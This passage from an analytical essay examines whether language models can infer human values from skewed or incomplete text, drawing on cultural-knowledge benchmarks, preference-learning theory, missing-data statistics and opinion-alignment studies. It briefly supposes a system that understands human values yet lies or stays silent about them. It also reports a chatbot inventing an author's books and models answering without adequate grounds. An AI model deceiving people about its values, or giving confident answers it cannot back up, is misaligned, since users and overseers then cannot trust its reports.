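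Trouillot was writing about historians, but his first two moments correspond closely to two terms in the first section's formula, the reporting rate and the fraction kept. The last two correspond roughly to which facts a model retrieves when it answers a question and which subjects developers decide are worth a benchmark.

Historians sometimes learn a good deal from records that officials made for their own purposes. Domenico Scandella, known as Menocchio, was a miller in northern Italy who told his neighbours that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk, and that the angels had appeared in it like worms. The Inquisition tried him in 1584 and again in 1599, when it sentenced him to death. A notary wrote down the questions and his answers, and the historian Carlo Ginzburg used these records for *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976).

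Menocchio could read, and Ginzburg compared his answers with the books he had mentioned. His recollections often differed from the texts, and Ginzburg attributed the differences to the oral peasant culture in which Menocchio had grown up. Critics have doubted that one eccentric miller can tell us much about peasants in general. The method is still promising because it treats a mismatch between a person and a text as evidence about things that nobody wrote down. It also requires a historian who knows what an inquisitor wanted to hear. The trial records have a lot about angels and very little about milling. Menocchio may have cared more about theology than milling, but the records aren't good evidence of this because the court would have asked about theology either way.

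### Four models and 300 scripts

Second-hand accounts might also give different models the same wrong ideas. To test this, Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left, began as pictures or has a religious use. Their answers matched Fukui's database 74.5% to 81.5% of the time.

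The four models tended to make errors on the same kinds of question. For each of the ten features, Fukui measured how far a model's rates of false "yes" and false "no" answers differed from what guessing would produce. These differences correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 between any two models. The models' accuracy on each script correlated much less, at 0.37 to 0.58. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 questions, and in 137 of those cases they attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, according to the database. Of the 172 questions, 75 were about religion.

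Fukui attributes this to training data that includes the same outsiders' descriptions. Scholars and missionaries wrote a great deal about sacred texts in unfamiliar scripts and less about shopping lists, so a model that has little information about a script labels it religious.

This is plausible, but the models' agreement alone doesn't show it. Some of their "errors" are probably mistakes in the database, and agreement on correct answers needs no special explanation. The database lists Arabic and the Japanese script hiragana as having no diacritics, although both use small marks that change how a letter sounds. It counts "right to left" as wrong for hieratic and demotic, two ancient Egyptian scripts that scribes normally wrote in that direction. Fukui concedes that Mongolian and Manchu could reasonably count as religious, because Buddhists copied scriptures in both.

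Hard questions also produce shared errors. On religion, the models were wrong 48% of the time on average. If they had erred independently, all four would have been wrong together on at most

0.484⁴ × 300 ≈ 16

scripts. The actual number was 75, so something besides the difficulty of the question made them agree. That could be a common textual source, a mistake in the key, or a reasonable guess that people have used nearly every script for religion at some point. Leaving religion out, 97 shared errors remain, and "yes" still outnumbers "no" by 62 to 35. Putting the same questions to people, or searching the training data for the descriptions, would help to separate these explanations.

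Fukui also argues that empires reduced the number of people who used certain scripts, which led to less online text in those scripts and, in turn, to worse handling by language models. In Adlam, a script that two teenagers in Guinea invented in the 1980s for the Fulani language, models need about 21 times as many tokens per character as in English. The later steps of the argument have good support, but the evidence for the full chain covers 45 scripts, and the more cautious of Fukui's two estimates is consistent with no effect.

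### What schoolchildren eat in Addis Ababa

Tests of everyday knowledge avoid some of these problems because the answers come from the people they describe. BLEnD, a benchmark from 2024, covers food, sport, work, family, education and holidays. A typical question is which snack schoolchildren in a given country eat most often. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and place in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* and invited other researchers to enter their systems. At least five local people answered each set of new questions from their own experience, without search engines or language models.

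The table shows the share of short answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that were correct when it was asked about the same place in the local language and in English.

| Place and language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 79% | 67% |
| Greece (Greek) | 69% | 64% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46% | 54% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41% | 60% |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 39% | 47% |
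| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 35% | 42% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31% | 43% |

For comparison, GPT-4.1 got 80% of questions about the United States right, and 32% of questions in Hausa about northern Nigeria.

The second column helps to separate a lack of information about a place from difficulty with its language as reasons for a low score. GPT-4.1 had a fair amount of information about life in Ireland but often couldn't give the answer in Irish. It did badly on Ethiopia in both languages, so it probably had less information about the place. GPT-4.1 got 65% of the questions about Tamil speakers in Singapore right and 39% of those about Sri Lanka, although the language is the same.

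The scores understate what models know. The software counts an answer as correct only if it matches a local person's wording after differences such as accents or word endings are removed, which works badly for languages with many forms of each word. When people checked one team's Persian answers, they scored the system 18 points higher than the software had. People in the same town also give different answers about snacks, so 100% is not a realistic score. The best system in the competition used GPT-5.2 with a searchable collection of cultural facts and averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as the older GPT-4.1 alone.

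That system scored 98% in Amharic on the questions published in 2024, while GPT-4.1 scored 35%. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some recent models had trained on the published answers. High scores on these questions are therefore very weak evidence that models have learned about Ethiopian life.

As with physical common sense, models are much better at recognising the right answer than at producing it. GPT-4.1 averaged 93% when it could choose from four options, including 85% on Morocco. But these questions are in English and the wrong options come from other countries, so a model can often succeed by ruling out the foreign answers.

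All the languages in this test have a written form. The test covers habits that people can name in a word or two, but not moral judgments, which also vary among small-scale societies. A model may correctly name what an Ethiopian child eats after school but be unable to describe what the child's grandmother says while she prepares it.

### Nine thousand hours

Speech recordings can include people who don't write. In 2023, Meta released models for over 1,100 languages that it had trained on recordings of people reading the New Testament aloud. The recordings averaged about 32 hours per language, and most of the readers were men. They were enough to train software to transcribe many languages that speech technology had not supported, but they contain nothing about the speakers' daily lives because the speakers were reading a translation.

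Newer projects record people talking. African Next Voices, which announced its results in 2025, recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including Kikuyu, Hausa and isiZulu. The conversations cover everyday situations in farming, health and education. Google's WAXAL collection, from 2026, has about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in African languages, much of it from people describing pictures. Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana helped gather it.

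These are large collections for speech research and tiny ones for a language model. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, so 9,000 hours would come to

9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million words

That is less than 0.002% of the Olmo 3 corpus. Machine translation could add more text in these languages, but Vanmassenhove (2025) warns in *Losing our Tail, Again* that repeated training on such output can eliminate rare word forms.

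The design of a collection also limits what people say. Someone building speech recognition wants many voices, clear sound and short clips. A farmer's two-minute answer to a question about fertilizer suits that purpose well, but an old woman's hour-long story, interrupted by her grandchildren, does not. Projects that need volunteers with smartphones will also miss many of the people who can't read. Speech collections have started to fix the shortage of first-hand material, but mostly on subjects the collectors chose.

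### Stories for winter

In the 1960s the folklorist Barre Toelken recorded a Navajo man, Hugh Yellowman, telling stories about Coyote to his family. The English version of one story that Toelken published in 1969 reads like a simple animal fable. Some years later he returned to the recording with Tacheeni Scott, a Navajo colleague, and they found that the published version had left out much of the performance. Yellowman changed his voice for different characters, and the children's laughter showed which parts of Coyote's behaviour they recognised as wrong. When Toelken asked why he told the stories, Yellowman said that children who heard them would grow up to be good people.

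A system that learned about Navajo values from the 1969 text would get the plot but little of the moral teaching, because the listeners supplied that by laughing. Better transcripts can help. Dennis Tedlock, who translated stories of the Zuni of New Mexico, started a new line at every pause and used capital letters for loud speech. A video would preserve more. But a language model is most likely to get a transcript in plain prose, and software that prepares text for training would probably strip out some of Tedlock's layout.

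Part of a story's meaning can also depend on who tells it and when. Navajo families tell Coyote stories only in winter. Someone who reads one in July gets all the words but breaks a rule that mattered to the teller.

Communities that restrict recordings often do so because some knowledge is meant only for certain members. In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men in Australia went to court to stop the sale of a book containing religious secrets that Aboriginal men had told the anthropologist Charles Mountford decades earlier. They objected that women, children and uninitiated men from their own communities might read it. The court agreed that Mountford had learned the secrets in confidence and blocked the book's sale in the Northern Territory.

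Some communities object to outsiders profiting from their language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days from about 2,500 people reading phrases aloud. The station used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and refused to sell them or release them under an open licence. Schools had once punished Māori children for speaking their language, and Te Hiku did not want foreign companies to sell it back to those children's grandchildren. Its licence allows uses that benefit Māori. The station later criticised OpenAI for training its Whisper speech model on Māori audio from the web.

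The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous data network published in 2019, include the similar but more general requirements that data benefit the people it comes from and that those people have authority over it. The principles don't settle who speaks for a community when its members disagree. For example, an elder may want to keep a story private that a granddaughter in the city would like to hear on her phone.

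Refusal can also make a corpus less accurate. Mountford's notes, mission grammars and court records stay in libraries whatever the descendants decide, so leaving out first-hand recordings can leave the outsiders' accounts unchallenged. A developer who took a community's wishes seriously would have to consider removing some of those accounts too, which is difficult when a corpus has little information about where its texts came from.

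Toelken's articles about the stories are still in print, but he eventually sent more than sixty hours of tapes back to Yellowman's widow, knowing that the family might destroy them. He had come to worry that people might play the tapes in the wrong season, and that the stories could do harm if strangers treated them as material.

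## Inferring human values from incomplete text

Hugh Yellowman told his Coyote stories so that the children listening would grow up to be good people. Most writing isn't meant to do this, but a lot of it still shows what people approve of. Advice columns, court judgments, novels and angry hotel reviews contain evidence of what somebody wanted or couldn't stand. Some researchers therefore hope that a machine could learn a good deal about human values by reading, even though the written record has gaps.

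### The cat and the empty fridge

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences. In his proposal, the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them mainly by observing people's choices. One of his reasons for optimism was the amount of writing available, most of it about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it".

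Accounts of people getting upset matter because they can reveal values that instructions leave out. Russell imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and then detects the cat. Its decision must reflect that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Recipes rarely mention this, but many people have written about losing a pet.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell explains that a machine could form a prior by reading many novels, which show what characters choose and sometimes why. The prior would be a set of starting beliefs about people in general. The machine would then revise it for each person it dealt with, perhaps on learning that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

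Answering questions after his 2017 talk, Russell accepted that the evidence is lopsided, saying that books only talk about "kings and princes and elite white male people doing stuff". He expected a well-designed machine to interpret such evidence correctly but didn't explain how, beyond calling it a complicated problem.

Gaps in the text matter more under Stuart Russell's approach than they would for a machine that followed a single moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he said that nobody he knows in the field plans to give machines one universal set of values. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, including those who have never written a word. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) notes that people have long been trying to work out what they really want.

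### The mother in the burning building

In a 2007 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A genie grants the wish without saving her. The wish left out nearly everything the person cared about, including that their mother survive unhurt.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and its judgments about which outcomes were good or bad were close to an average person's. Barnett stressed that GPT-4 stated these judgments openly enough for anyone to read and use them, whereas a system might understand people's values and still lie or stay silent about them.

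Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about any of this. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently intelligent system to predict what people approve of, and that the hard part was getting the system to want those things. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Other critics thought average human judgment would not be good enough for a system with far more power than any human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also distinguishes knowing about values from caring about them. It says that training on human text plausibly gives a model an early grasp of concepts such as honesty, but that the model could understand honesty without having any motive to be honest.

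Gaps in the record mainly affect what a system knows. A system that cared about nobody would be dangerous even if its training data covered every human life. But caring about everybody wouldn't stop a system from hurting people by misjudging what they want. We can learn little about such mistakes from Barnett's evidence, because his examples, which include the burning building and an overflowing cauldron, are cases on which nearly everyone agrees. It is much harder to judge what a man with dementia would want at bath time, and an average person might not do well at that either.

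### From thin coverage to a skewed picture

The worry about incomplete text amounts to this argument:

1. Some people and some parts of life have thin coverage.
2. What goes unwritten differs in value from what people write: it matters more to them, or less, or in another way.
3. A system that learns from the text can't correct for the difference.
4. Its picture of human values is therefore skewed.

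The first premise is sound as long as "thin" doesn't mean "absent". Dementia carers write very little in public compared with the hours they spend caring, but even a fairly small corpus can contain enough blog posts about family and friends to take decades to read.

Evidence for the second premise is patchier. Carers tend to post on forums when something has gone wrong, and relatives of people with dementia usually rate the person's quality of life lower than the person does. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, writes that social outliers are often the most active people online. He gives no figures, but research on political posting in the United States is consistent with his claim. Online material can also be skewed towards the positive. Replies to dementia carers are mostly positive in tone, and holiday photos make family life look happier than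 it is.

A proper test would involve asking a random sample of carers what matters most in their lives and comparing the answers of those who post with the answers of those who don't. Yin and colleagues compared forum users with non-users, but they surveyed only carers who had already found a dementia charity online.

People who feel very differently may still value the same things. A carer who posts about a dreadful night and a contented carer who posts nothing may both want some sleep, enough money for the heating and a father who is comfortable. A reader can learn that carers want sleep from one honest post, much as they can learn that bananas are yellow from one children's book.

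Posts are much worse evidence of how strongly people want one thing compared with another. Carers who post at four in the morning may differ from carers who have never felt the need to post in whether they would give up another year of sleep to keep someone out of a care home. To know what most carers would say, a reader has to know how many there are of each kind. The second premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about trade-offs than as a claim that whole categories of human value are missing from text.

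### Sixteen posts against forty

The third premise depends on why the text is missing. Suppose that of 1,000 carers, 800 find care mostly rewarding and 200 don't. Contented carers seldom feel any need to post, so only 2% of them do, compared with 20% of the others. If each writes one post, the web has 16 posts from contented carers and 40 from the rest. Anyone who took the posts at face value would conclude that 29% of carers find care mostly rewarding, when the true share is 80%.

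Unhappy carers may post more than other carers, but we can't confirm this from the posts alone, because very different populations could have written the same posts.

| Carers who find care mostly rewarding | How many of them post | How many of the others post | Resulting posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 20% | 16 and 40 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 8% | 16 and 40 |
| 29% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 16 and 40 |
| 10% | 16% | 4.4% | 16 and 40 |

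In the third row, everyone is equally likely to post and the face-value reading is correct. In the last row, it is contented carers who post more, and the face-value reading is too optimistic. The reason all four rows look alike is that

odds in the text = true odds × (a / b)

where a is the share of contented carers who post and b is the share of the others who do. In the first row, the true odds are 800 to 200, or 4, and a/b is 0.1, so the odds in the text are 0.4, which is 16 to 40. The text gives only the product. For any true share between 0% and 100%, some ratio of posting rates would produce the same posts.

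The true share cannot be identified from the text, however much of it we collect. With a million carers instead of a thousand, every row would still give post counts of 16,000 and 40,000, so we could not tell which row is correct.

The economist Charles Manski has shown how much we can conclude in such cases without making assumptions about the missing people. Suppose that of 1,000 carers, 944 posted nothing and 16 of the other 56 are content. The share of all carers who are content could then be anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the 944 are content, to 96%, if all of them are.

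### When the missing people can be counted

Statisticians would describe the first row as data that are "missing not at random", a category that comes from work by Donald Rubin in 1976. Let Y stand for whether a carer finds care rewarding, X for facts that we know about every carer, such as age, and R for whether she posts. Data are missing at random if

P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X)

In words, once we know a carer's age, how she feels about care tells us nothing more about whether she posts. If the equation fails, the data are missing not at random. (When posting depends on neither age nor feelings, as it would if everyone rolled dice to decide, the data are missing completely at random, and the posts are a fair sample.)

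The name is confusing, because data can be "missing at random" when posting is very uneven. Suppose that half of 1,000 carers are under 50. In this group, 70% find care rewarding and 10% post, whatever they feel. Among the older half, 90% find it rewarding and only 2% post, again whatever they feel. The younger carers write 35 contented posts and 15 others, and the older ones write 9 and 1. Contented posts make up 44 of the 60, or 73%, which is too low. But a reader who can see each writer's age, and who knows that the two groups are the same size, can work out the share in each group and average them:

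(70% + 90%) / 2 = 80%

This correction requires knowing which group each writer belongs to and how many people are in each group, including those who don't post. Web text rarely provides either piece of information.

When the data are missing not at random, as in the example with 16 posts and 40, no adjustment for age or income is sure to fix the problem. Outside information about either unknown in the formula would fix it. If researchers found that contented carers were a tenth as likely to post as the others, they could divide the observed odds of 0.4 by 0.1 to get the true odds of 4. They could also ask carers directly. A random sample of 100 carers who all answered honestly would usually give a figure within eight percentage points of 80%, which is far more accurate than the uncorrected figure from a million posts.

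Surveys have missing answers too, and some people report less trouble than they have. In a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. The economist Amartya Sen, who drew attention to the survey, thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier. He argued that people who have had little for a long time may learn not to expect more, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that they have what they need.

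### What people bother to mention

The skew in text may help a system learn human values. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people report more of what they value, even when it is unsurprising. If so, a topic's share of the text would be a fair guide to how much people care about it, even if it poorly reflects how many hours they spend on it.

This reply is promising for comparing topics within one person's writing, but their own example of hair colour shows how novelty distorts the counts. People do mention ordinary brown hair, which came up 594,997 times in their web text. Red hair came up 382,989 times, far more than its share of the population would predict. How often a topic appears reflects its value to the writer, how surprising it is and what the writer expects readers to enjoy, and the count doesn't separate these. The reply also doesn't help with people who post nothing, because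 they leave no text to count.

Complaints are useful evidence of what people value. Gordon and Van Durme point out that readers can infer from "I hadn't slept in days" that people normally sleep every day. Readers can also infer that the speaker minds going without sleep. The 40 posts by unhappy carers may likewise contain a good list of what makes care bearable, because each writer is likely to mention what she has lost. A daughter who writes that her father no longer asks about the neighbour's dog shows that those conversations mattered to her.

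But people only complain about losing things they had or expected to have. While the father still chats about the dog, nobody posts about those chats. Sen's example of the widows shows that people may also stop complaining about a lack they have got used to, and infants can't complain in words. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how much something matters. People probably post more about hospital parking charges than about whether a dying parent knew they were there.

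Another reply is that a capable model could learn who posts and why, then allow for it. Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work at Oregon State University that did this for simple facts. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen will probably mention her birthplace if she was born in Egypt, but is less likely to if she was born in Canada, because readers will assume so. A system that has learned this pattern can treat a missing birthplace as evidence that she was born in Canada.

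A language model might make a similar inference about carers. Its training data probably includes the fact that people visit support forums when they need support, so it could infer that many silent carers are doing all right. A system can check its rule about Canadians' birthplaces because some writers do state them, but nothing in the posts shows how the silent carers feel. Some may be content, and others may be too tired or busy to type. A model that accounted for the forums' skew could raise its estimate above 29%, but it would have no way to tell whether to stop at 50% or 90%.

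The most convincing reply is that outside data often reach a model as text. A model trained on a published survey of carers can use it to correct the impression it got from forums, just as it can use official statistics to correct for the number of articles about plane crashes. The third premise is false wherever someone has asked a representative group the right question and published the answer. It is much stronger for questions that nobody has asked, and for people whom surveys seldom reach. Douglas Lenat, who led a project called Cyc to give computers common sense, once reported that the system had concluded everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it knew of from that time were. Current models are unlikely to make that mistake, because they have been trained on text about censuses and peasants, but they can't learn from any survey whether the peasants of a particular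 village would have traded a day's rest for a second cow.

A model can have the right figure and still fail to use it. Models that could describe what a car wash is for still advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk there. Similarly, a model may accurately quote a survey when asked how carers feel, but make a carer as miserable as the ones on the forum when asked to write a story about her.

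### Three remarks instead of one

Russell's plan was for a machine to correct its prior by getting to know people. If a model forms the wrong impression of people from text, some arithmetic shows how quickly this correction could work.

In an invented conversation, a carer mentions that she looks forward to the afternoons. Say that a contented carer is three times as likely to make this remark as an unhappy one. The rule for updating is to multiply the odds by three. A system that had started with the true odds of 4 would move to 12, which makes it 92% sure that she finds care rewarding. A system that had started from the forum's odds of 0.4 would move only to 1.2, or 55%. It would need two more remarks of the same strength, each adding independent evidence, to catch up:

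0.4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 10.8, or 92%

So a tenfold error in the prior takes about two extra pieces of evidence to correct, which is not much in a long conversation. The error matters more when the system receives only a single question, or when it gives its prior so much weight that it doesn't ask questions or take account of the answers. It matters most when the system has no conversation with the people whose values it is inferring. A local council that asks a chatbot whether carers would prefer a day centre or a weekly payment gets an answer based on the prior, and so does a relative who asks what a man who can no longer speak would want.

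### Losing at Go on purpose

Film from a camera on a seamstress's head avoids the usual reporting bias of written accounts, since it records the dull hours along with the interesting ones. But even a complete record of her behaviour would not fully reveal her preferences.

Russell illustrates this with Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who lost a match to a computer in 2016. Some of Lee's moves lost games, but nobody thinks he wanted to lose. To infer his goals from his moves, an observer needs an account of how human thinking falls short.

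In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply that account. They write a person's behaviour as

π = p(R)

where π is what the person would do in every possible situation, R is how much they want each outcome, and p is the planner, the process that turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer can at best learn π. Many pairs of p and R produce exactly the same π, so the observer can't tell which pair is right.

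Lee's moves, for example, fit the ordinary explanation that he wanted to win and sometimes miscalculated. They fit equally well if he wanted to lose but was so bad at it that he played like a champion. They also fit if he was perfectly rational and wanted only to make exactly those moves, including the mistakes, or if he wanted nothing and moved out of habit.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for inferring people's values from their behavior, because silly explanations are among the simplest. For example, once you have described a player's moves in a game, it takes only a few more words to add that he wanted to make them. The true explanation is longer because it has to include his ambition, his fatigue and the limits on how far ahead he can look.

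No further observation of Lee's behaviour would show which planner he had, since all the explanations agree about everything he would ever do. By contrast, a good survey would solve the problem of the 1,000 carers. More observation can also resolve an everyday ambiguity that Russell describes in the interview. Someone taking money from a cash machine may be a customer, a thief or an actor, and noticing a film crew would show that the person is an actor.

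People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all day, and they are usually right. They can do this because they assume a lot about one another, such as that professional players want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that a machine has to get them from a source other than observed behavior.

Text is one source of evidence about human values. People write "I wish I'd stopped sooner" and "I only stayed for the money", stating directly that what they did differed from what they wanted. Using these statements requires assuming that people are mostly sincere and right about themselves, but most of us already assume this. A recording of a seamstress working until ten at night can't show whether she loves the work or needs the overtime. If she wrote one sentence about it, a reader would have a much better idea. Such sentences are most often missing for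 the people whom text covers least.

### An unbroken vase

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, starts with the example of a robot that has to cross an unfamiliar room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told the robot about vases, but someone has been living in the room, and the vase is still intact. The occupant must have been walking around it, which suggests that she doesn't want it broken.

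The method considers every history that could have led to the present state of the room and asks how likely each would be under different preferences:

P(s | R) = Σ P(history | R), summed over all histories that end in s

Here s is the state the robot finds, and R is again what the person wants. As a made-up example, suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of knocking it over on any given day, and someone who did care would have a 1% chance. The vase would survive a week with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, in the first case and 0.99⁷, or 93%, in the second. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about it by about 120.

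Shah and colleagues tested this method in small simulated worlds, where it let a robot avoid some harmful side effects that its instructions didn't cover. Real homes are harder because the method needs a model of how the room works and some idea of how long the person has been there. It also assumes that people's actions roughly serve their preferences, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised still applies.

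The idea is attractive for lives that are little written about because the occupant doesn't have to write, speak or even be present. In our carer's house, the father's chair faces the window, his cup has two handles, and a pillow lies at the foot of the bed where his heel would rest. A visitor could infer that somebody wants him to see the street, drink without help and not get a sore.

The visitor couldn't tell whether the occupants value things that take no effort to preserve. A vase in a far corner would survive whether or not anyone cared about it. Conversations about the neighbour's dog leave no trace in the furniture. A room also reflects what its occupants could afford and who had the power to arrange it. The chair may face the window because the daughter likes the idea of him looking out, even though he would rather face the television.

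### A newborn who can read

All of these methods treat values as facts that a system could find out from the outside. But Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied tacit knowledge, thinks people build their moral compass by means that language models don't have. Collins and Thorne cite earlier work for this claim, and Collins's 2024 article gives the fullest version of it.

Collins divides growing up into stages. Small children learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas at home, and later learn to read and write at school. A language model begins with writing, partway through the school stage, and has nothing that corresponds to the years at home.

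Collins speculates that morality starts with naming things. A parent who always calls a rattle a rattle teaches a baby that some statements are right and others wrong. Learning to speak therefore means learning to tell the truth, which is the first step towards a moral sense. Relatives and neighbours then reinforce it. Some families have very unusual values, but the people around them don't reinforce those values. Online, Collins argues, such values can attract a following and look much like any others.

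To show that the argument isn't about consciousness, he imagines a newborn who can read and who learns about the world only from the internet. The baby would be conscious, but he thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world, because nobody would have told it which of the many sources to trust.

Collins overstates his case when he writes that there is no truth or stability on the internet. Even the crude software that Gordon and Van Durme ran on a mixture of books, news and blogs found 327 statements that the earth may go round the sun and only 126 of the reverse. Collins's main example of a missing moral compass is that ChatGPT credited him with books he hadn't written, which is clearer evidence of unreliability than of missing morals.

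Collins's argument is also in tension with his own research on expertise. He holds that someone who talks with a community for long enough can understand its work well enough to pass as a member in a test, without ever doing the work. If talk can teach someone to understand physics this way, it isn't obvious why a very large amount of text couldn't teach a model to understand ordinary decency. Collins would answer that the talk has to come from a small group who trust each other. But that is an objection to mixing everyone's writing together, and developers already try to undo some of the mixing in post-training. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and warns that we should watch who is doing it.

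The claim about upbringing could mean that models lack information, because parents teach right and wrong aloud, thousands of times, in remarks like "gently, she's asleep" that people rarely write down. Linguists have transcribed some of this talk, and more recordings would help, though families might reasonably refuse. The claim could also mean that children come to care about right and wrong because they love the people who teach them. In that case, a perfect transcript of every childhood would teach a model what parents say without making it care about right and wrong, which is Yudkowsky's point about knowing and wanting. Collins seems to mean some of both. He allows that future systems might get something like an early upbringing if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

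The follow-up, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), classifies 13 ways models fail. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the paper also says that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" early in life, which includes knowing when there is enough evidence and when to admit they aren't sure. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have good grounds.

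This is easier to test than a moral compass. Someone could give a model the 56 posts from the invented example, along with the total of 1,000 carers, and ask what share of the carers find care rewarding. A good answer would be that the posts aren't enough to tell, because the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 96%. A model with the response imperative would answer 29%, which is the share among the posts.

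## Whose values language models reproduce

A good survey includes people who never post online, so researchers can use surveys to check how well a model represents human values. They ask the model the survey's questions and compare its answers with the respondents'. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues did this with 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They call the collection GlobalOpinionQA.

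### A good democracy or a strong economy

One of the questions is whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. A chatbot model from Anthropic gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose that answer.

To score the match, researchers can work out how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's answers into the population's. This is the Wasserstein distance, W, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turn into a similarity score between 0 and 1:

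similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1), where W = Σ |F_m(k) − F_p(k)|

N is the number of possible answers, F_m(k) is the probability the model gives to the first k answers combined, and F_p(k) is the share of people who chose one of them. With two answers, W is just the difference between two percentages. If we count everyone who didn't choose the economy as choosing democracy, the model's similarity to Americans is

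1 − |0.0135 − 0.412| ≈ 0.60

and its similarity to Russians is 0.18. The measure also takes account of the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a town answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each set of answers with the average of the two and ignores the order of the answer options. On this question, it gives similarities of 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians, on a scale from 0 to 1. With either measure, researchers average the scores over all the questions.

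### The first studies

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public on OpinionQA, their set of 1,498 Pew questions. They also compared the models with 60 groups of Americans, all of which were closer to the national average than any model was. Most models resembled the public about as much as Democrats resemble Republicans on climate change.

All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Mormons were also poorly matched. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match slightly, but the gaps between groups remained. One of the newest models, text-davinci-003, gave over 99% of its probability to a single answer on most questions. Its answers were almost unanimous in approving of President Biden, unlike those of real Democrats.

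Anthropic's model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When Durmus and colleagues asked it how a Russian would answer, its answers moved closer to Russian opinion on average but sometimes overshot. About 31% of Russians, and the same share of Americans, said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave that option a probability of 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it.

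In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, asking the model each question 1,000 times. Its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the model was less similar to nations that were culturally further from the United States (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers suspect that the training text is the cause, since people outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies are less likely to read, write and use the internet. But similarity correlated more strongly with national income (0.85) than with internet use (0.69), and rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides internet use.

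GPT also did a task like the one Luria used with hammers and logs. It had to choose which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together. People who sort by category choose hair and beard, while people who sort by use choose hair and shampoo. GPT sorted by category about as often as people from the Netherlands and Finland do.

National averages hide differences within a country, which AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, examined. They matched 303 Egyptians who had answered the World Values Survey with 303 Americans of the same age, sex, social class, education and marital status. Then they described each person to four models and had the models answer 30 questions as that person. With partial credit for near misses, GPT-3.5 scored 49% on the Egyptians and 65% on the Americans. (These scores leave out questions that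 both members of a pair answered in the same way.)

The researchers had predicted that models would do worse on a working-class person from Aswan, in southern Egypt, than on an upper-middle-class person from Cairo. They were right about class, since scores averaged over both countries rose with social class and with education. Their main results don't show whether living in Aswan made a separate difference. The models matched older people better than younger ones, the reverse of the OpinionQA result. However, the models were given each person's age here, while in OpinionQA's main test they answered without any description of a person.

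### What has changed since

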